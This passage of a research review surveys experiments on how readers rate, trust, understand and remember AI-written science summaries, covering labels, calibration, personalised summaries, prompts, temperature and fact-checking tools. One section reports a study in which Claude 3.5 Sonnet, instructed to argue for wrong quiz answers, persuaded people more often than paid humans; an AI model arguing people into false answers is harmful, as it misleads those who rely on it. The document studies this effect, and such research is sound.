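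In other research, AI labels had little effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most of them believed the labels on policy messages, but the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026) reviewed 47 studies of journalism, 28 of which reported a result on credibility that was clear enough to classify. Most of those 28 showed no effect, or one that depended on the topic, the wording of the label or the design of the study.

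### How well the pattern holds up

These studies suggest that readers tend to favour AI-written text when they don't know its source and rate it lower when they do. Akpinar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students preferred ChatGPT's correct answers to those of experts when the source was hidden, but showed a bias towards humans once the answers were labelled.

*Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the pattern. The researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately, so reactions to the text can be separated from reactions to the label. The 366 participants, in 11 countries across Africa and Asia, worked in research, policy and related fields, and over 80% had at least a master's degree. Each read a blog post about food research, written by either a human or ChatGPT running on GPT-4, with a statement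 about its author that could be true or false.

Readers rated the AI-written posts 5 to 6% lower than the human-written ones when both carried a human byline. Labelling a human post as AI-written had no significant effect, and correctly labelling an AI post roughly closed the gap. The findings on authorship and labelling are both the opposite of the usual pattern, but the main results are weak, significant only at the 10% level.

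Besides naming AI, the label in this experiment stated that the authors had reviewed and edited the content and took "full responsibility" for it. A reader could reasonably find that more reassuring than "generated by ChatGPT", so the results may reflect attitudes to human oversight more than attitudes to AI. Akpinar and colleagues' informed readers, who liked human abstracts edited by a model, may also have been responding to human oversight.

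Differences in audience probably explain much of the disagreement over unlabelled text. The AI-written posts were about two school grades easier to read than the human ones, but these highly educated readers preferred the more technical versions. Markowitz's readers were members of the public, and even they thought simpler writing came from a less intelligent scientist. The press writers at *Science*, who scored ChatGPT's briefs poorly, were specialists too, though they knew which briefs ChatGPT had written.

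Ratings also depend on which human text the AI text is compared with. Scientists' significance statements and Cochrane summaries are often hard to read, and a model can easily improve on them. None of the blind comparisons used a popular article by a skilled science writer. The evidence that readers prefer unlabelled AI text is therefore strongest for lay readers comparing it with text by a specialist who isn't practised at writing for the public. Labelling text as AI-written lowers ratings in some settings, but the penalty is usually small and often absent. It is largest where the alternative author is a scientist.

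### Why the ratings don't track correctness

Readers who don't know the source respond mostly to qualities such as order and neutrality, which a model can give to any content, as it did to the fringe physics. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) shows how much these qualities can raise ratings without any new research. Models passed science texts about artificial sweeteners along a chain, each rewriting the previous version. Readers rated the versions at step 101 between half a point and a full point out of 7 more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Their intention to use artificial sweeteners did not increase.

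Readers' impression of one quality can also affect how they rate others. Keenan and colleagues gave the human and AI posts identical visual presentation, but readers who didn't know that AI had written a post rated its visual presentation lower. If readers' opinion of the writing affects how they rate the look of the page, it probably also affects how they judge the accuracy of claims they can't check.

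A label fails for a different reason, which is that it applies to the whole text and is the same for every text. Suppose readers give an accurate summary of the belorin trial 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy, and a summary that invents a drop in strokes 3.8. If an AI label takes 0.16 points off each, the ratings become

accurate summary = 3.9 − 0.16 = 3.74

false summary = 3.8 − 0.16 = 3.64

The gap is still 0.1, so the readers are no better at telling the summaries apart, only a little more doubtful about both. That could be an improvement if they had trusted chatbots too much in general, but it also means doubting correct information. In the sunscreen and nutrition experiments all the information was correct, so any loss of trust made readers' judgment of that text less accurate. It might still have been a sensible reaction from someone who knew only that chatbots make mistakes.

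Ratings can partly reflect whether a text is correct when readers know the subject, as the science graduates in Bajpai and colleagues' experiment did. They could judge the text by what they knew as well as by its style, and a label or disclaimer doesn't give readers that knowledge.

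## What readers believe, understand and remember

A good rating doesn't show what a reader believed, understood or remembered. To measure that, researchers ask people how likely a model's answer is to be right, let them use its answers in a quiz, or test them on what they have just read. Few of these experiments used summaries of scientific papers. Most used exam questions, trivia or health reviews, so their relevance to science communication varies.

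### The model's confidence and the reader's

When a model picks an answer, it assigns a probability to each option, but users normally don't see these figures. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with readers' confidence in the same answers. The researchers recorded the probability, then had the model explain its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, and estimated how likely the model was to be right. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader gives it 0.95.

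An invented example shows how the study's two measures differ. Suppose a model answers 20 science questions. It is 90% sure of ten answers, and nine of those are right. It is 50% sure of the other ten, and five are right. Overall, 14 of the 20 (70%) are right. A reader who sees only the model's fluent explanations gives each answer an 80% chance of being right.

The first measure, calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its size:

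calibration error, model = (10 ÷ 20) × |0.90 − 0.90| + (10 ÷ 20) × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0

calibration error, reader = |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10

The second measure, discrimination, is how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. The 14 right and six wrong answers make 84 pairs. The model was surer of the right answer in 45 pairs and equally sure of both in 34, and a tie counts as half:

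discrimination, model = (45 + 34 ÷ 2) ÷ 84 ≈ 0.74

discrimination, reader = (0 + 84 ÷ 2) ÷ 84 = 0.50

A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. On discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

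Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. Some of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers used to easier questions could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader who overrates every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

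A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this measure, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. If longer explanations raised a hypothetical reader's estimate of the model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the model would still be right 70% of the time. The reader's calibration error would double from 0.10 to 0.20, and discrimination would stay at 0.50.

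Expressions of doubt lowered readers' confidence. They were less confident when they read "I am somewhat sure" than when they read "I am sure", and much less confident still when they read "I am not sure". So the hedges that models remove when they rewrite findings probably matter to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues also used the data from this experiment to simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need some knowledge of the subject to find a better one.

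The researchers suggest that ordinary explanations sound so sure because a model, once it has committed to an answer, may write the text that best supports it. Their procedure would have encouraged this, since the model had to explain a choice it had already made. The three models are old, and the questions had short factual answers, so the figures may not apply to a current chatbot's account of a research paper.

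### Explanations, sources and contradictions

People can doubt an answer and still use it, so measuring what they do with it is also useful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented model. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

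Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They would therefore help people using a model that is nearly always right, but could harm those using one that is often wrong.

Sources also increased people's reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did. Unlike explanations, they reduced reliance on wrong answers, perhaps because people opened the links and found that the pages didn't support the answer. The benefit could be smaller in everyday use, because participants in an earlier study of AI search that Kim and colleagues cite rarely clicked on the links.

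People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, less even than on a wrong answer with no explanation. In a preliminary study in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, some treated inconsistency as a warning sign. The evidence from the larger experiment is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally when the researchers generated the responses, so people may have distrusted those three answers for other reasons. Many errors also involve no contradiction, as when a summary presents a 26-week result as if it held indefinitely.

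Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A convincing wrong explanation may therefore lead people to accept the error and make them less likely to ask the question that might have exposed it.

### Models that argue for a wrong answer

Theta's responses were fixed, but a chatbot can reply to objections. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a model and people with a financial incentive could talk others into a wrong answer.

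In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. One group of 180 people worked alone, while the others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question, and the human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

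| Answer the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong one. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, the quiz-takers Claude tried to persuade were more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

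The 45.7% includes many people who would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, because there were only two options, so it is higher than the share whom Claude deceived. The difference of 10.3 percentage points between Claude and the human persuaders (95% CI 5.9 to 14.8) is a better measure of Claude's advantage. The human persuaders were ordinary participants recruited online, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would compare with a teacher, a salesperson or an experienced science writer.

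Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded more people because it wrote with more conviction, which would fit the effect of "I am sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. They analyzed the persuaders' messages but did not vary conviction experimentally, so other differences in the writing could also be responsible.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. The researchers think quiz-takers learned that Claude was unreliable. That is easier to learn when about half of the advice is deliberately wrong. Someone using a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong, on subjects they can't check, has much less opportunity to learn it.

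The experiment shows that warning people about unhelpful advice and paying them for correct answers doesn't fully protect them from a confident argument. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead people about science, so the experiment doesn't show how often their users come to believe false answers.

The results for right answers show that the same persuasive ability can also correct mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including ones about vaccines and faked moon landings. This finding counts against the idea that chatbots mainly spread false beliefs. It also fits the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where facts persuaded people and falsehoods didn't seem to help.

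### How readers interpret a general claim

A text that contains no clear falsehood can also mislead readers. Models often turn results into generics, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", and the effect depends on how readers understand such sentences. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 192 laypeople, 240 experts and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The experts had postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. All but 13 of the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical of the public.

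Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each appeared as a generic statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants used five-point scales to rate how broadly the conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers asked each model the same questions in 50 separate runs.

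The table shows how ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |

When a psychologist writes "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners' self-disclosure", one of the sentences in the study, lay readers may therefore take the claim more broadly than the psychologist meant it. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than a postgraduate degree. But those groups had only about 20 people each, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

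The laypeople and models weren't necessarily wrong. Some of the 18 sentences stated well-established findings, such as that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, for which a high rating may be more accurate than a low one. The breadth ratings are also ambiguous, because some participants may have rated how broad the sentence sounded and others how broadly they thought the finding applied.

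Past-tense claims seemed narrower than generics by 0.36 points on average, but the difference varied by type of reader. The published coefficients imply a difference of roughly 0.7 points among psychologists, only about a quarter of a point among laypeople, and almost none for the two models. A scientist who carefully uses the past tense therefore can't rely on lay readers to notice that it limits the claim. If models treat "reduced" and "reduces" as equally broad, that may help to explain why they so often change one to the other in summaries.

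Participants rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points on average. This difference came mainly from the experts. Judging by the coefficients, laypeople found the two forms about equally credible. Press officers and others might defend exaggeration by arguing that cautious claims are less convincing, but these results give that argument little support.

Participants rated hedged claims 0.14 points less credible than generics. But the study combined two different kinds of hedge, and participants' comments suggest that they disliked "might" much more than "the study suggests". One wrote that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

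Peters and colleagues asked both people and language models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. Among the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense and 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose the generic in 4% of its runs and "this study suggests" in 56%.

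ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with the overgeneralised summaries that earlier versions of ChatGPT produced, but the experiment didn't include a summarising task, and a model's stated preference may be a poor guide to how it writes. DeepSeek's choices in the experiment were close to those of the human participants, yet an earlier version of DeepSeek often turned restricted conclusions into general ones in its summaries.

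### Two studies that disagree about understanding

Plain-language summaries are meant to help people understand research. Two experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether language models write better ones. Yue Guo, a researcher at the University of Illinois, worked on both.

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 scientific abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people. A model wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four of the prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. The readers were 150 US crowdworkers without medical training.

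Readers rated the models' summaries about as highly as the human ones, and the models' summaries scored as easier to read on standard formulas. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. A test of free recall showed no significant difference. The summaries that the prompts were meant to make simplest got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

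The comparison between human and model summaries used all 1,346 complete responses from crowdworkers, and the quality of those answers is a concern. Only 459 passed a stricter check, which required a correct answer to an attention question and a completion time in the middle half of all completion times. The timing rule alone would remove about half of any sample, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the responses were careless.

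In the second experiment, *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries tailored to the reader. Fifty US adults without medical training each read six summaries of Cochrane reviews on different subjects. The first three were Cochrane's published, expert-written summaries. For the other three, participants first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract, and the chatbot then used the conversation to write a personalised summary.

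Participants scored an average of 9.03 out of 12 on comprehension questions about the expert summaries and 9.83 on those about the personalised ones (95% CI for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 people, 27 did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 did equally well. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and three medical annotators chose four for each review. Readers were supposed to be able to answer them from the plain-language summary alone. At that stage, this apparently meant the experts' version, so the questions don't seem to have favoured the AI summaries.

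However, everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have raised the later scores. Chan and colleagues chose this order because people who had already learned to question a chatbot might have read the expert summaries differently. They found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, and scores jumped when the personalised ones began, so gradual practice is a less likely explanation. Only a study that varied the order could rule it out.

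Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 dropped out before the end, so the final sample was also partly self-selected. Those who stayed may have been more interested in the task or more comfortable with chatbots.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results:

- The participants in the second study had discussed each review with a chatbot before they read its summary, so they had spent more time on the subject. The gain may have come from the conversation as much as from the summary.
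- The personalised summaries addressed what each reader had asked about. The summaries in the first study were the same for everyone.
- In both studies, people understood the shorter text better. The human summaries were the shortest in the first study, while in the second the AI summaries averaged 285 words and the experts' 398.

Length is the simplest of these explanations, but neither study tested it. An experiment comparing AI and human summaries of equal length, with and without a conversation beforehand, would show which differences mattered.

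The studies' results also differ on whether readers know how well they have understood. In the first, people who gave higher ratings tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. In the second, readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, but ratings had practically no correlation with comprehension (0.08 at most).

### What personalised summaries get wrong

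Comprehension improved on average, but the conversation seems to have misled some people. Five participants scored at least two points lower with the personalised summaries, and Chan and colleagues read their conversations to find out why.

One participant had asked about programmes to promote healthy eating and exercise in childcare centres. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. Another asked only for definitions of medical terms and then missed questions about the treatment's results and side effects. A third had asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot emphasised that doctors recommend them for children over two. When asked which age group raised safety concerns, the participant chose the older children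 instead of those under two.

In the last case, the chatbot's answer drew attention to the wrong fact but was not exactly false, so a check for hallucinations might well have missed it. The evidence is only suggestive, because these five people had done unusually well on the expert summaries, averaging 11 out of 12, and some drop was likely anyway.

The researchers also tested whether personalisation makes summaries less accurate. Five models wrote summaries for no particular reader, for a reader described in a list of facts, or for the same reader described in a short first-person story. Another model, GPT-5.2, then checked the claims. It compared restatements of the abstract with the original, and explanations the summaries had added with five passages from the medical database PubMed. Each claim scored 1 if it was supported, 0.5 if partly supported and 0 if unsupported.

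| Model | Restatements: no profile | List | Story | Explanations: no profile | List | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.918 | 0.671 | 0.515 | 0.582 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.628 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.534 |

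Every model's scores fell when it wrote for a particular reader. They fell more for the added explanations, which readers are likely to value most in a personalised summary. The scores for explanations are too low, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the five passages don't cover it. But this flaw affects all three conditions, so it doesn't easily explain the drop.

The team also looked for summaries that introduced or reinforced biased ideas about protected groups. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced none. Qwen3 4B, a small model, had the highest rate, 6.5%, when it received the reader's description as a story. These figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures because the checking model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of sampled summaries.

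None of these rates apply directly to the summaries the 50 participants read, which the chatbot tailored to their questions rather than to a profile. The participants might have understood those summaries well and still absorbed an occasional unsupported explanation. The comprehension questions covered the reviews' aims and results, so they would not have detected such an explanation.

### Learning and memory

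The effect of AI text on factual learning also depends on what the text replaces. *Generating the Past* (2025) compared AI summaries of historical events with expert blog posts and Wikipedia articles in two experiments. People who read the AI summaries did significantly better on a test of factual knowledge. The advantage remained when they knew that AI had written the summary, and also when the summary was politically slanted.

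Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports seven experiments by researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State University, in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health. Those who used chatbot summaries learned faster than those who searched the web, but had shallower knowledge and could offer fewer concrete facts afterwards. When they wrote advice based on what they had learned, other people found it less informative and less trustworthy.

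These results are compatible. People may learn a set of facts better from a clear summary than from one long article, but those who search have to compare several sources and decide what matters, which probably helps them remember it. This suggests that a chatbot is a reasonable substitute for a difficult scientific article but a poorer one for looking into a scientific question oneself.

A misleading summary can also distort what people remember. In an experiment with a traffic video, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found that 83.6% of people recalled a key detail after an accurate summary, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. The difference of 38.8 percentage points may reflect help from the accurate summary as well as harm from the misleading one.

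A chatbot can have a similar effect by asking questions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a chatbot, five of which were misleading, and others answered a survey. The chatbot that ran on a language model amplified false memories.

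Both experiments concern events that people could watch on video, and remembering a car or a crime is different from remembering the result of a clinical trial. Readers of science may be more vulnerable. A witness can check a false account against their memory of the event, but someone who learns about a trial only from a chatbot's summary has no earlier version to compare it with. If the summary leaves out that the drug was tested against a placebo, the reader can't supply that detail from memory.

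## What reduces the errors and the misplaced trust

### Asking the model to be accurate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Peters and Chin-Yee tried two such instructions on six of their ten models. One included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate outputs in an earlier study of prompts. The other told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion.

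| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| All six (out of 600) | 315 | 345 | 386 |

Asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). The share of summaries with such a conclusion rose less steeply, from 53% to 64%, and DeepSeek alone accounts for 41 of the 71 extra ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, by seven summaries, which may be chance.

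The "step by step" prompt made no clear difference overall (p = 0.59), but two models showed large changes in opposite directions. LLaMA 3.3 produced 13 fewer generalised summaries with it and DeepSeek produced 22 more, so a prompt that helps with one model may do harm with another.

Belem and colleagues had more success with instructions about what to preserve. They added three sentences to their requests for a paraphrase or news-style rewrite of a scientific finding: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed the expressed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across five models. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

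The prompt's third sentence, about certainty, did the most to correct the bias towards sounding certain. In paraphrases, the first two sentences lowered the share of upward shifts in certainty only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the third lowered it to 19.4%, about the same as the share of downward shifts. Around 40% of the rewrites still shifted in one direction or the other, though some of these shifts are probably false alarms by the judging model, which no prompt could remove.

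One request for accuracy backfired, although the others helped. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of little else. This idea is untested, and the later results count against it, because "Do not hallucinate" is also a prohibition and didn't make the rewrites any worse.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt that backfired did not specify what to keep, and a model would probably not treat changing "reduced" to "reduces" as an inaccuracy. The prompt may also have produced longer summaries. A single present-tense claim is enough for a summary to count as generalised, and a longer summary is more likely to contain one. Comparing the summaries' lengths would test this second explanation.

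The two studies also measured different things. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a generalisation in the first study but would probably not count as a change in certainty in the second, so a single prompt could improve one score and worsen the other. Until someone codes the same summaries both ways, the best-supported advice is to write prompts that name the feature that matters, such as the degree of certainty, and to expect only a partial improvement.

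### Making the model less random

The same two studies disagree about temperature. At 0, a model always picks the word it rates as most likely.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Some of those run through a programming interface (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2, LLaMA 2 and 3.3) | GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
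| Task | Summarise an abstract | Reword a single sentence |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Measure | Generalised conclusions, coded by people | Changes in certainty, judged by a model |
| Result at 0 | 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion | 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly upward |

At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3.5 Turbo generalised in 61% of its summaries of all 200 abstracts. Cutting those odds by the estimated 76% would lower that to about 27%, half the 54% found in the abstracts themselves. The summaries would then be unfaithful in the other direction, narrower than their sources. The true drop is probably smaller, because the estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between abstracts, and such models tend to give more extreme odds ratios than the raw counts. Peters and Chin-Yee list counts for each model only at 0.7 and on the websites,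 so the size of the drop is unclear.

Both results could be right. A model summarising at temperature 0 may stay closer to the source's wording, including its past tense. A model rewording a sentence has to replace "may" or "suggests", and its most likely replacement may be a stronger word. This is a guess, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers could have Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, summarise and reword the same abstracts several times each at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1, then score every text for breadth and certainty. If breadth falls at 0 while certainty rises, the studies are measuring separate effects. If the direction of the change depends on the task, the task explains the conflict.

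Other studies of temperature don't settle the question, because they don't measure how broad or certain a summary's claims are. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found that 0.1 gave the greatest overlap in wording with reference summaries, but a summary can drop a "may" and still overlap almost completely. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), models summarized 120 texts at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. At every setting, human raters preferred the models' summaries for coherence at least as often as the human-written ones, so readers are unlikely to notice from the prose that the temperature was badly chosen.

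### Checking the text against its source

GPT-4 Turbo mostly failed to identify its own wrong explanations, so a useful check has to use something outside the model, such as the source. Plain-language summaries are hard to check against the source because good ones add material. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), people with biomedical training classified the sentences in 200 human-written summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews. They classed 44% as explanations that went beyond the abstract, such as definitions and background. About two-thirds of those had no matching sentence in the abstract, so a program that compared the summary only with the abstract could wrongly flag many of them.

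PlainQAFact, the checking program that You and Guo built, works through a summary one sentence at a time:

1. It classifies the sentence as a restatement of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. It picks out key phrases and writes a question that each phrase would answer.
3. It looks for the answer in the abstract. For an added explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
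4. It scores how closely the answer it found matches the phrase in the summary.

The score for the whole summary is an average weighted by the number of sentences of each kind:

score = (s × nₛ + e × nₑ) ÷ (nₛ + nₑ)

where s and e are the average scores for restatements and explanations, and nₛ and nₑ are the numbers of each. If nine sentences score 0.9 and one dangerous sentence scores 0, the summary still gets 0.81. An editor would do better to look at the lowest sentence score than at the average.

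The table shows how often three methods scored a correct summary higher than a faulty one in tests by You and Guo, where 50% is chance. The methods are PlainQAFact; QuestEval, an older program that also works by asking questions; and GPT-4o, used directly as a judge.

| Checker | PlainFact (human-written) | CELLS (human-written) | FareBio (model-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 93.8% | 66.1% |
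| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| QuestEval | 70.1% | 66.4% | 86.4% |

The excellent scores in the first two columns come from tests in which the faulty summaries were human-written ones that GPT-4o had altered to make them wrong. Such errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, especially for GPT-4o itself. On summaries written by language models, PlainQAFact's result was too uncertain to rule out chance performance (99% CI 48.8 to 82.1). You and Guo blame the FareBio data, which contain only 33 faulty summaries and have incomplete labels. The complaint is fair, but model-written summaries are the ones that most need checking.

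On summaries made up only of added explanations, PlainQAFact's score rose from 72.7% with the abstract alone to 81.0% when it also looked things up in the textbooks and StatPearls.

A check of this kind probably misses much of the overstatement that other studies found. Suppose the abstract of the invented belorin trial says that belorin "may" lower blood pressure in adults aged 50 to 70 with mild hypertension, and a summary reads "Belorin lowers blood pressure in adults aged 50 to 70." If the program used both texts to answer what belorin lowers and in whom, it would miss the lost "may" and might treat the two patient groups as a match. You and Guo didn't test for lost hedges or broadened claims.

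Human experts can look for both, but they are slow and don't always agree. In You and Guo's study, annotators often disagreed even on whether a sentence restated the abstract or added to it (kappa 0.43). Checking models' answers to the background questions for medical reviews took people up to an hour per review.

### What publishers and evidence organisations require

Publishers and evidence organisations mostly rely on people to take responsibility for using AI and to disclose it. On 11 November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support research reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) published a joint position on AI. According to New York Medical College's notice *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, authors are responsible for their decision to use AI and must show that it won't compromise their work. They should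 also declare any use of AI to make or suggest judgements, which includes drafting plain-language summaries and text about the strength of the evidence (Flemyng, 2025).

Cochrane's earlier policy on writing, which Flemyng presented in a training session, barred crediting AI tools as authors and required a detailed description of the tools and the content they generated. Cochrane has since extended its conflict-of-interest policy to AI-related interests and begun a study to evaluate AI tools, according to its *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026).

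The most specific instructions concern translation. Cochrane tells the people who edit AI translations to correct omissions, additions, contradictions and fabrications, and to match the wording of GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence is. Matching that wording can help editors notice lost hedges, because they have a fixed phrase to compare with the text. Many other rules require "review" without specifying what a reviewer should look for.

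Journals have similar rules. The University of Baghdad's *Declaration of generative AI in scientific writing*, for one of its journals, lets authors use AI only to improve readability and language. It tells them to edit the result carefully because AI can produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". AlphaGalileo's *No AI authors, no fake citations* (2026) reports that a team audited the rules of 15 major publishers and found that they agreed on principles but varied greatly in practice. In March 2026 the team published a checklist, agreed by a panel of experts, for authors to declare how they used AI in each section of a paper.

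These rules apply to people who write papers and reviews, but not to the university press officer who turns a paper into a news release or the reader who pastes an abstract into a chatbot. The press team at *Science* decided for itself, after its trial, not to use ChatGPT to write its releases. Disclosure also doesn't correct errors by itself, so someone still has to check the text.

### Showing readers both sides

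Most chatbot answers reach readers without an editor's review. A general disclaimer barely changed readers' ratings in the sunscreen experiment, so other researchers have tried giving readers better information for judging an answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions. Participants with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a stand-in for web search, were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim. Those who read a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim.

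The explanations therefore seemed as good as searching and much faster. But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and on those, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
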